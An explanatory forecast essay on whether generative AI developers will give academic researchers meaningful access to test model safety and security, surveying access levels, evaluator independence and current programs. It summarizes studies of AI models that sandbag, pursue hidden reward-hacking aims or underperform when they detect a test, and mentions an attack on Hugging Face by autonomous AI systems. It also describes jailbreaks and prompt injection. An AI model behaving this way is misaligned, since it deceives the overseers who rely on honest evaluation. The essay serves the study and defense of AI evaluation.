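# Will generative AI companies let academic researchers test their security, and what will follow?

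## What is being asked, and who the parties are

Generative AI models are programs that respond to requests by producing text, images or computer code and, increasingly, by taking actions on a computer. A few companies, usually called developers, train and sell the most capable models. The largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers test their own models and publish part of what they find. Outside researchers also test them, looking for ways to misuse a model and for harmful behavior that the developer missed or did not report. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organization Humane Intelligence objected at an October 2024 workshop to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing mostly needs the companies' consent. Axios' *The people testing AI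 for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as depending on developers' voluntary cooperation with outsiders.

The question is a forecast of whether the large developers will give university researchers enough access to test the safety and security of their models, and what will happen if they grant it, grant only part of it, or refuse. A few companies will decide on access, and an observer could settle that part by reading the terms they offer and checking which researchers received access. The effects of access are harder to observe. They depend on whether the testers find important faults and whether anyone then fixes them.

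Researchers can get access without finding anything useful, and can find useful things without special access. A developer could admit fifty professors for a week each and learn nothing. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, points out that researchers with no special permission have found real weaknesses in released models, including ways around safety measures and failures in languages with little training text. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. Estimating the probability that university testing will lead to safer models therefore takes two numbers for each level of access (full, partial, none): the chance that developers settle on that level, and the chance of a good result if they do. The overall probability is the sum of the products of each pair.

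### How a model reaches the public

A developer trains a model by adjusting the numbers in a very large network, called weights, step by step until the network predicts its training material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. When a version looks good enough, employees start using it, often as an agent that writes code or runs experiments, and this can go on for some time before any customer sees it. Release usually means that the public can use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive replies. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect, so researchers mostly don't need permission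 to test them.

A university researcher with no special arrangement has no access to a closed model until its release, and then gets the same access as a customer, to a finished product with filters around it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warned that these filters can hide the model's underlying capabilities, and that request limits can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. The developer can also replace the model behind the interface. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial remedy, showing that a statistical method for analyzing answers to individual test questions can detect such a change from outside.

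Evaluators invited by a developer get broader and earlier access. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave outside bodies early checkpoints of GPT-5 and versions with fewer safeguards. But the time allowed can be short, and Charnock and colleagues noted that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less.

Until recently, outsiders rarely saw models during the period of internal use. That began to change in February 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, strengthened the case for looking this early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful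 external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a testing organization, had an interest in that conclusion because it was by then preparing to work inside developers itself. The point about timing still holds, because testing a model after internal use cannot prevent harm during that use.

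### What an outsider can do with a model

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. Every ChatGPT user has this access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any auditor should have, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in actual use. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues add that results depend heavily on how the tester asks.

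With white-box access, the tester can inspect or alter the model's weights and its internal activity. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, study more closely how the model works, and retrain it. Retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Grey-box arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. They let the tester see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

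Deeper access is riskier for the developer, because someone who can read enough of the model's internals may be able to reconstruct part of it. But the developer doesn't have to hand over a copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer keep the weights on its own servers and let the tester work on them through an interface.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide the unedited version, called the raw chain of thought, from customers. It can help a tester tell whether a right answer came from a sound method. OpenAI has shown it to some invited evaluators, who could then look for cases in which a model deliberately did worse because it had detected a test. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, because the tester reads more of what the model writes but cannot look inside it.

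Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects attacks through public competitions and tries them on new releases. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With permission to make enough requests, a tester can produce such figures using black-box access alone.

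### Safety and security

Security concerns attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it reads the text on a user's behalf. Other attacks try to extract training data or the model itself. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described getting a model to reveal personal information from its training data and stealing parts of a commercial model. Someone who stole the complete weights could run the model without any of the developer's filters.

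Safety covers harmful or deceptive behavior by the model, with or without an attacker. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. In one of its examples, a user who means no harm asks for the right dose of a drug, and a wrong answer could be dangerous. A model that conceals its abilities during a test is also a safety problem.

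Safety and security overlap in practice. If a jailbreak yields instructions for a weapon, an attacker has defeated a safeguard and the model has contributed to harm. Developers and researchers use both words for the access discussed here. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's priorities for its safety assessors include testing whether safeguards survive jailbreaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats safety and security practices together as the subject of an audit. The British government's testing body, founded as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

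The question of whether academic researchers may test a model's "security" therefore covers its safety too. Company policies still distinguish between the two. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most developers' promises of legal protection covered traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized account access, but not research on what the models themselves say and do.

### Four kinds of evaluator

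Academic researchers hold posts at universities, which pay their salaries, and grants fund most of their projects. They can decide for themselves to test a released model, since anyone with an account can start, although the developer's terms of service may forbid it. For deeper access, they must apply or be invited.

Nonprofit evaluators rely largely on donations. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. Developers invite nonprofits in and set the requirements for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing the most advanced models and for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company being evaluated.

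Commercial auditors sell testing, and the developer typically picks and pays them. The largest commitment so far is from Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture mainly helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors, nonprofit or commercial, payment in money or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and payment does not depend on the findings. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations asked for a stricter rule under which an evaluator working inside a developer would have no other significant business with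 it.

Government institutes are publicly funded. The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments choose the institutes' staff, but the institutes have largely relied on agreements with developers for access to models before release. Because the institutes are official bodies, their tests can look like government approval of a model. But the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

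The deepest access has gone to invited specialists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company. They come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. None of these organizations is a university, so such announcements don't show progress for academics.

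Academics nevertheless offer numbers and a range of expertise that the specialists cannot easily replace. Each developer works closely with a few organizations. By comparison, hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed the 2024 letter in which Longpre and colleagues asked for a safe harbor, a promise that developers would not punish good-faith testing. A university also has people who study almost everything a model might affect. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter include a professor who co-directs a center on technology and brain development and another who works on nuclear disarmament. Specialist evaluators focus on a narrower set of dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

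Tenure also helps, because a professor who has it can publish an unwelcome result and keep the job, while a firm or nonprofit that depends on invitations may not be invited again. The signatories evidently take that risk seriously, since they ask for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. Doctoral students, who do much of the testing in universities, don't have this protection.

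Academics also need to publish, since their careers depend on papers that set out their methods so that others can repeat the work. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 could make this difficult, because they require the company's written approval before an assessor publishes and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A professor who accepted early access on those terms would give up some of the freedom to publish that distinguishes a professor from a contractor.

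Universities also have a practical handicap. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments on an open-weight model instead of running their own, because few organizations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise. That reason is fair for the most expensive tests but hardly applies to red teaming, where a researcher may need only an account, a budget for requests and some assurance of keeping both.

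### Timeline

- **March 2024:** Researchers publish an open letter asking developers for a safe harbor.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors.
- **May 2026:** METR publishes its report on AI agents inside four developers.
- **September 2026:** The heads of several developers call for embedded evaluators.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic announces that METR staff have begun to receive employee-like access.
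- **November 2026:** OpenAI names its first four embedded assessors.

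## Deciding what counts as meaningful access

Developers can say they give researchers access whether they hand out free credits or open their training records to outsiders. To compare these offers, a forecaster has to know how much a tester could find under each and whether the public would learn what the tester found.

### Experiments in which access changed the finding

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret aim and then had four teams look for it. The intended aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns which kinds of answer to give. The researchers invented a set of flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It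 also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores through any flaw in the scoring.

The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests and did not find the aim.

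This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. That team lacked both the model's weights and its training data. The successful teams' methods included studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of access helped. This matters for universities because open-weight models usually come without their training data.

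Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately did worse on tests, under certain conditions. A second group tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Black-box methods failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well. Probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, did better, but the first group had trained in behaviors that could fool the probes.

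Further training was better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. Training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Still, permission to retrain a model is very useful to a tester who cares more about how capable it is than about whether it was sandbagging.

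*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also used retraining to expose weak safeguards, in models from which developers or researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. As few as 16 steps of further training could undo the best removal methods. The success of attacks on a model's internals also gave a cautious estimate of how well new attacks through ordinary prompts would do, so a tester with deep access can learn something about prompts nobody has tried yet.

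These experiments provide quantitative support for the case that Casper and colleagues made against black-box audits in 2024. Casper also co-wrote the tampering study and both of the 2026 proposals discussed below, so the agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it would be from independent researchers.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sorted outside access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how testers can access the model, what information they get about it, and how long they have. The researchers wanted to reduce false negatives, where the tester misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where the tester overstates the danger.

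At AL1, an evaluator has black-box access before release. The developer supplies checkpoints, the chain of thought, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the input and output filters. It also shares the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), an outline of the training data, and a statement on whether its own tests gave conflicting results. The evaluator has at least 20 business days, a figure from the EU's code of practice. AL1 mainly prevents a tester from mistaking a refusal for an inability. If the ordinary version refuses to explain a procedure and the helpful-only version explains it well, the model has the ability. But Charnock and colleagues expect testers at this level to catch only the obvious weaknesses.

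AL2 also lets the tester fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tester's own examples, which reduces false negatives. The tester can see the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, and can change how the model chooses among words. This makes estimates less noisy, which reduces both false positives and false negatives. The tester can also see the filters' responses, and so can tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. The developer adds a detailed account of how it ran its own tests.

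AL3 is white-box access, including gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. The developer also gives the evaluator a breakdown of the training data, the full reports and transcripts of its internal tests, and more than 20 business days. This level can reveal faults that questioning the model misses, such as a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. It also lets the evaluator check the developer's safety claims against the records behind them.

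In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and of no developer that had allowed evaluators more than 20 business days. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach". More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A tester who has the entire training set but can only prompt the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, and a tester who has only a week doesn't have time to read the training records.

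The levels suit specialists who test for dangerous abilities before a release, so they need some adapting for universities. An ordinary customer account falls below AL1 because it offers neither the helpful-only version nor a way to switch off the filters. But a professor studying a released model has no launch date to meet and can take months, as long as the developer keeps the same version available.

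### What it costs to rule out a rare fault

Suppose a researcher wants to show with 95% confidence that a model does some harmful thing less than once in 10,000 runs. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance has to be 5% or less, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* this is very close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *p* at one in 10,000, the researcher needs 29,956 runs in which the harmful thing never happens. If it happens once, the researcher needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

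The table below shows the cost of 30,000 runs at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with a limit of 50 requests a minute. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text. The prices, the request limit and the lengths of the runs are all assumptions.

| Kind of run | Assumed length | Cost per run | Cost of 30,000 runs | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
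| One question and answer | 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $0.03 | $900 | 10 hours |
| Agent task of 40 requests | 200,000 tokens in, 20,000 out | $1.50 | $45,000 | 17 days |

A university group could pay for the question-and-answer test out of petty cash, but the agent task costs much more. With an assumed $10,000 to spend on model use, the group could afford about 6,700 agent runs. If none showed the behavior being tested, the group could rule out only rates above about one in 2,200. Testing the same behavior in five languages would multiply the bill by five. The group would also need people or another model to judge every output, and the table leaves out that cost.

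Time is also a constraint. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had given it API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days. At the assumed limit, the agent test would not finish in that time even if it ran continuously from the start. A developer could fix this cheaply by raising the limit and supplying credits.

Deeper access can reduce the number of runs a test needs. If the fault shows up in a single word, as when an agent must answer "approve" or "reject", a tester with log-probabilities can read the chance of the wrong word from one request. This is harder for longer behavior, because a model can do the same harmful thing in many wordings.

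Another limit, which no budget removes, is that the calculation covers only the kind of input the researcher sampled. Thirty thousand runs without a failure on English questions are weak evidence about Welsh questions, and no evidence about what an attacker could find by searching for a prompt that works.

### When black-box testing is enough

Researchers can answer many useful questions with only black-box access. If a tester gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon, nobody needs to see the weights to confirm the fault. Common faults are also cheap to measure. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a researcher needs about 300 runs without a failure, which cost $9 at the assumed price for single questions. A black-box test of the finished product may also predict everyday harm better than an attack on the model's internals that no customer could carry out. And the sandbagging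 study shows that access to a model's internals does not guarantee an answer. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit minor updates and models that pose little risk.

A tester who finds nothing through prompts may have searched in the wrong place. For example, if a backdoor's trigger is a random string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and 30,000 guesses will almost certainly miss it. Filters also don't help once someone has stolen the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules on access to weights, arguing that API testing alone cannot identify some of the most serious risks.

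The argument for white-box access works against claims that a model is safe or lacks some ability. It is weak against a researcher who reports a fault or measures how often one occurs in ordinary use. Much academic red teaming consists of such reports and measurements, so requiring white-box access in every case would be too strict.

### Assurance levels and the AEF-1 standard

A tester with good access to a model may still have to take the developer's word for much else. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for rating how much confidence an audit deserves.

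- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. They can catch faults in that system but may miss a false or incomplete statement by the company.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and a wider view of the company, so they rely less on its statements. It reduces the error of judging a whole company by one model, when the danger may come from internal use or poor security.
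- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, with auditors taking less for granted and examining the full range of relevant systems and decisions.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged the two highest levels not yet feasible.

The levels describe audits of companies, which few professors want to conduct, but the question of how much a finding depends on what the developer said applies to any test. METR based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Its own tests were a small supplement. Such an assessment is informative, but it is weaker evidence than a test that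 METR designed and ran entirely by itself.

The evaluator's own interests can distort a finding as well. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to address this. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, and it published the standard with a checklist in December 2025. AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions", in the words of its full title. It requires that evaluators have enough access to assess whatever characteristic they are studying. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends that evaluators see relevant system prompts, internal test results, known vulnerabilities and information about training, and be able to fine-tune a model if its customers can.

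AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose conflicts of interest, and the checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. These conditions guard against a biased evaluator, and deeper access to the model would not.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found the conditions too weak. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no to the question about employment. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 included an evaluator who was discussing a job there, yet the checklist recorded a "No". The criticism is fair, and it would also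 apply to a professor who consults for a developer. But a developer's offer can be good even if some of the people who accept it have conflicts of interest, so the tests below apply only to the offer.

### Six tests

Together, the access levels, the assurance levels and AEF-1 suggest six things to check. The thresholds in the table are a judgment about what universities need, and a stricter reader could raise them.

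| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The researcher gets whatever access the question needs, up to AL2 | The researcher gets only the filtered product, even to study hidden abilities |
| Choice of questions | The researcher picks the subject, methods and measures | The developer sets the questions or can veto them |
| Time and resources | The researcher has at least 20 business days, a fixed version of the model and enough requests for a sound sample | Access ends, the model changes or the money runs out before the researcher can repeat the tests |
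| Legal protection | The developer promises in writing not to sue, report or suspend researchers who follow stated rules | The promise leaves out research on what models say and do, or protects only against lawsuits |
| Freedom to publish | The researcher decides what to publish, and the developer can remove only narrow kinds of secret by a deadline | The developer must approve the paper or can change its conclusions |
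| Open eligibility | Anyone who meets published criteria can apply and gets a reasoned answer | The developer invites whom it likes |

The **depth** requirement stops at AL2 because fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities in both the sandbagging and the tampering studies, and because developers can offer it without giving anyone a copy of the weights. AL3 would be better for finding backdoors, but no developer had met that standard by January 2026, so requiring it would not help to distinguish one offer from another. A program that covers only jailbreaks can pass with much less access, as long as it acknowledges that failing to find problems proves little.

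Researchers can easily lose their **choice of questions** without noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirming developers' evaluations and claims among the uses of outside assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is also designed around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Checking claims is valuable, but harms the developer has made no claims about may go untested. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company chose.

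The developer can also weaken a freely chosen test by watching it. If its staff can read the test questions, they can train the next model on them, and that model's score will rise even if it is no safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argued that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust without privacy for evaluators. But complete privacy would make it harder for the developer to spot a tester who misuses the access. A reasonable compromise is to let a separate security team see the requests, but not the people who train models.

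**Time and resources** often determine whether the other promises are useful. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources, and doctoral students have fewer resources than Apollo. Twenty business days is a minimum that suits a team with its tests ready, but a researcher who has to design a method first will need a good part of an academic year. Allowing that much time with a released model requires little of the developer beyond keeping the version running.

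**Legal protection** requires both a legal safe harbor, in which the developer agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and a technical one, in which it agrees not to suspend their accounts or to let them regain access on appeal. The technical safe harbor is needed because an automatic filter can't tell whether 30,000 requests for help with a weapon come from a laboratory or a criminal, and a suspended account ends the study just as a lawsuit would. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbors on condition that researchers follow established good practice. A developer can set that condition and still pass if it says in advance what the practice is.

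**Freedom to publish** still allows some secrets. A paper need not include working instructions for an attack, and a developer should have the chance to correct factual errors. The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 2026 would allow redaction for a limited time only, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such redaction can still remove. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A nonprofit with an established name can still publish something useful on those terms, but an academic whose readers expect to check the evidence would have trouble getting such a paper through review.

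**Open eligibility** distinguishes academic access from developers' arrangements with a few specialists. A developer can reasonably ask for expertise, an ethics review and secure computers if it applies the same criteria to everyone. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from being influenced by the hope of future access. Published criteria reduce that pressure because the developer then has to explain why a researcher who qualified last year no longer does. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also says that embedded evaluators should not replace broader access for independent researchers.

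Outsiders can score an offer on these tests only if its terms are public. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25 earlier works and proposed that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. An outsider could use that information to score an offer on most of the six tests. If a developer keeps the terms secret, it is safest to assume that the arrangement fails the test of freedom to publish, since the researchers evidently cannot describe even the conditions they work under.

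Access is meaningful only if it passes all six tests. This standard is strict because failing one test can make passing the others useless. A researcher with full white-box access but no right to publish informs only the developer, and one with perfect legal protection but only 500 requests cannot measure anything rare. For the forecast, full access means university researchers get terms that pass every test. Partial access gives them something beyond a customer's account, such as credits, a safe harbor or a helpful-only model, but fails at least one test. A customer's account on ordinary terms counts as no access.

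## What university researchers can get today

In December 2026, a professor can get free use of a leading model fairly easily, but will struggle to get permission to attack one. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer thousands of free subscriptions to scientists who want AI's help with their research. Both give small credits to people who study AI safety, and both relax some filters for users they have vetted. Each of these programs fails at least two of the six tests.

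### Free subscriptions for scientists

The largest program gives academics free use of ChatGPT rather than access for testing its security. OpenAI launched the program, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, in July 2026 with 10,000 places and plans to reach 100,000 through 2027. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), each participant would get roughly what a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets for $200 a month and could invite four collaborators. Collaborators count toward the total, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, so the first 10,000 places might cover as few as 2,000 research teams.

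OpenAI designed the program for people who use AI in their work. Applicants describe their intended scientific use, and OpenAI's suggestions range from protein modeling to writing grant applications but don't include testing the model. Axios pointed out that the program doesn't offer access to weights and training data, the main request from people who study AI itself.

OpenAI has since reduced its offer. According to its help page *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, updated in late November, new self-serve grants provide three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. A professor who studies AI could qualify, because computer science is an eligible field. The others are all in science, mathematics and engineering, so a law professor or a psychologist probably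 could not qualify, even though breadth of expertise is one of the best reasons to involve universities.

A professor who did qualify could look for jailbreaks by hand in the public product. Collecting large samples would be impractical because the seats have usage limits and the offer doesn't include API credits. OpenAI also reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, though it would publish only aggregate findings. The account is the same as a customer's apart from the price, so it counts as no access for the forecast, even if the program reaches all 100,000 people.

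Anthropic has a similar program, with 10,000 seats for laboratories at universities and nonprofit research institutions. A standard seat is free for a year, and one with five times the usage costs $15 a month. The head of a laboratory applies and then adds members, up to 25 according to the University of Rhode Island. If every laboratory added 25 members, the seats would cover fewer than 400 laboratories. Scientists who need more can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science program for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

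### Credits for studying the models

Under the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, researchers accepted to study the safety of its Claude models receive $1,000 in API credits, a fiftieth of that maximum, and more only in rare cases. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. It doesn't reply to applicants it rejects or explain why, so the program fails the test of open eligibility. It also funds only the safety and alignment topics it considers high priority.

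OpenAI also offers up to $1,000, valid for a year. It reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to pay, so a researcher who just misses a deadline could wait about four months. OpenAI allows a wider choice of research questions. Its suggested topics include red teaming, robustness and how models work internally, and it invites proposals on others. It particularly encourages applications from early-career researchers and those with little money.

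At the prices assumed in the previous section, $1,000 pays for about 33,000 single questions or 667 agent tasks. If a fault never appeared, the researcher could rule out rates above about one in 10,000 for questions, but only those above about one in 220 for agent tasks. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, were twice the assumed ones, so $1,000 would buy half as many of each, before any discount for repeated input. The credits are therefore enough for much ordinary red teaming but far too small for studying rare behavior in agents, where developers' own testing most needs checking.

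For researchers who study jailbreaks, usage policies are a bigger problem than money. Anthropic does not exempt participants from its usage policy, and it takes action when too large a share of an account's prompts, measured against a threshold, break the policy. A jailbreak study consists largely of such prompts. OpenAI also holds participants to its usage policies, even though it lists red teaming as a research topic. It invites researchers to appeal if they think it has warned or suspended them in error. Appeals are one part of a technical safe harbor, but they help only after the work has stopped.

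A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption from the company's rule through an internal process. This might help a professor whose former student now works there, but not one without such contacts. It also gives researchers who have contacts a reason to avoid quarrelling with the company.

Neither program offers access to non-public models. Anthropic reserves those for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Its credits don't cover fine-tuning, although in May 2026 Anthropic was offering a preview of fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service. Both programs therefore fall short of AL1, the lowest of the three access levels.

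Researchers who stay with public models keep more freedom to publish. Anthropic doesn't require researchers to get its approval for papers as a condition of the credits. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy. A clause in the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 lets researchers include results from publicly available models in academic papers without the written approval the company otherwise requires.

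### Bounties and fellowships

Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards outsiders for reporting faults. Bounties suit researchers who are good at finding attacks, but they are less useful to someone who wants to measure how often a model gives bad medical advice, or who searches carefully and finds nothing, since neither has a successful attack to submit.

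Fellowships provide more time. Anthropic planned the pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people over six months. By 2026, it was running several groups a year for four months each, with funding and a mentor, and more than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. But fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, so the fellowship gives them little access that they could not buy. Anthropic also selects the fellows and expects projects to fit its research priorities, so a student would learn a lot but would not be testing Anthropic's models as an independent academic.

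### Vetted access with fewer filters

Developers now sell some models in two versions, one with strong filters for everyone and one with weaker filters for vetted users. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the less restricted version is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, and the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

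For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and universities can apply:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply too, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
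- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time.

The two-day target is short by the standards of research access. A university laboratory would find the middle tier harder to enter. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' own red teams, testing firms and government teams, but has no category for academic groups. It also requires background checks and devices that the organization controls, and the device rule is awkward where students work on their own laptops.

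The program's purpose limits its value for testing AI. Approved users may look for weaknesses in their own organization's systems, or find and disclose faults elsewhere under bug bounty rules. A study of how well Claude attacks a university-owned practice network might qualify, but an attempt to defeat Claude's remaining safeguards would not, because the usage policy still applies in full. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

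OpenAI's vetted access follows the same pattern. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's terms for trusted access in the life sciences allow only the biology research described in the approved application. Anthropic also has a life-science program, developed with the US government. These arrangements may help a biologist a great deal, but a colleague who wants to know whether the model would help a terrorist can use them only if that question counts as biosecurity research.

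| Offer | What it gives | Wait | Tests passed | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safety research credits | $1,000 for public models | Monthly review | Freedom to publish | Depth, legal protection, eligibility |
| Anthropic: Fellows Program | Four months' funding and a mentor | Set application rounds | Time and resources | Depth, choice of questions, eligibility |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Fewer cyber filters | Two days to over two weeks | Eligibility, for the lowest tier | Choice of questions, legal protection |
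| OpenAI: safety research credits | Up to $1,000 for public models | Up to about four months | Choice of questions, mostly | Depth, resources, legal protection |
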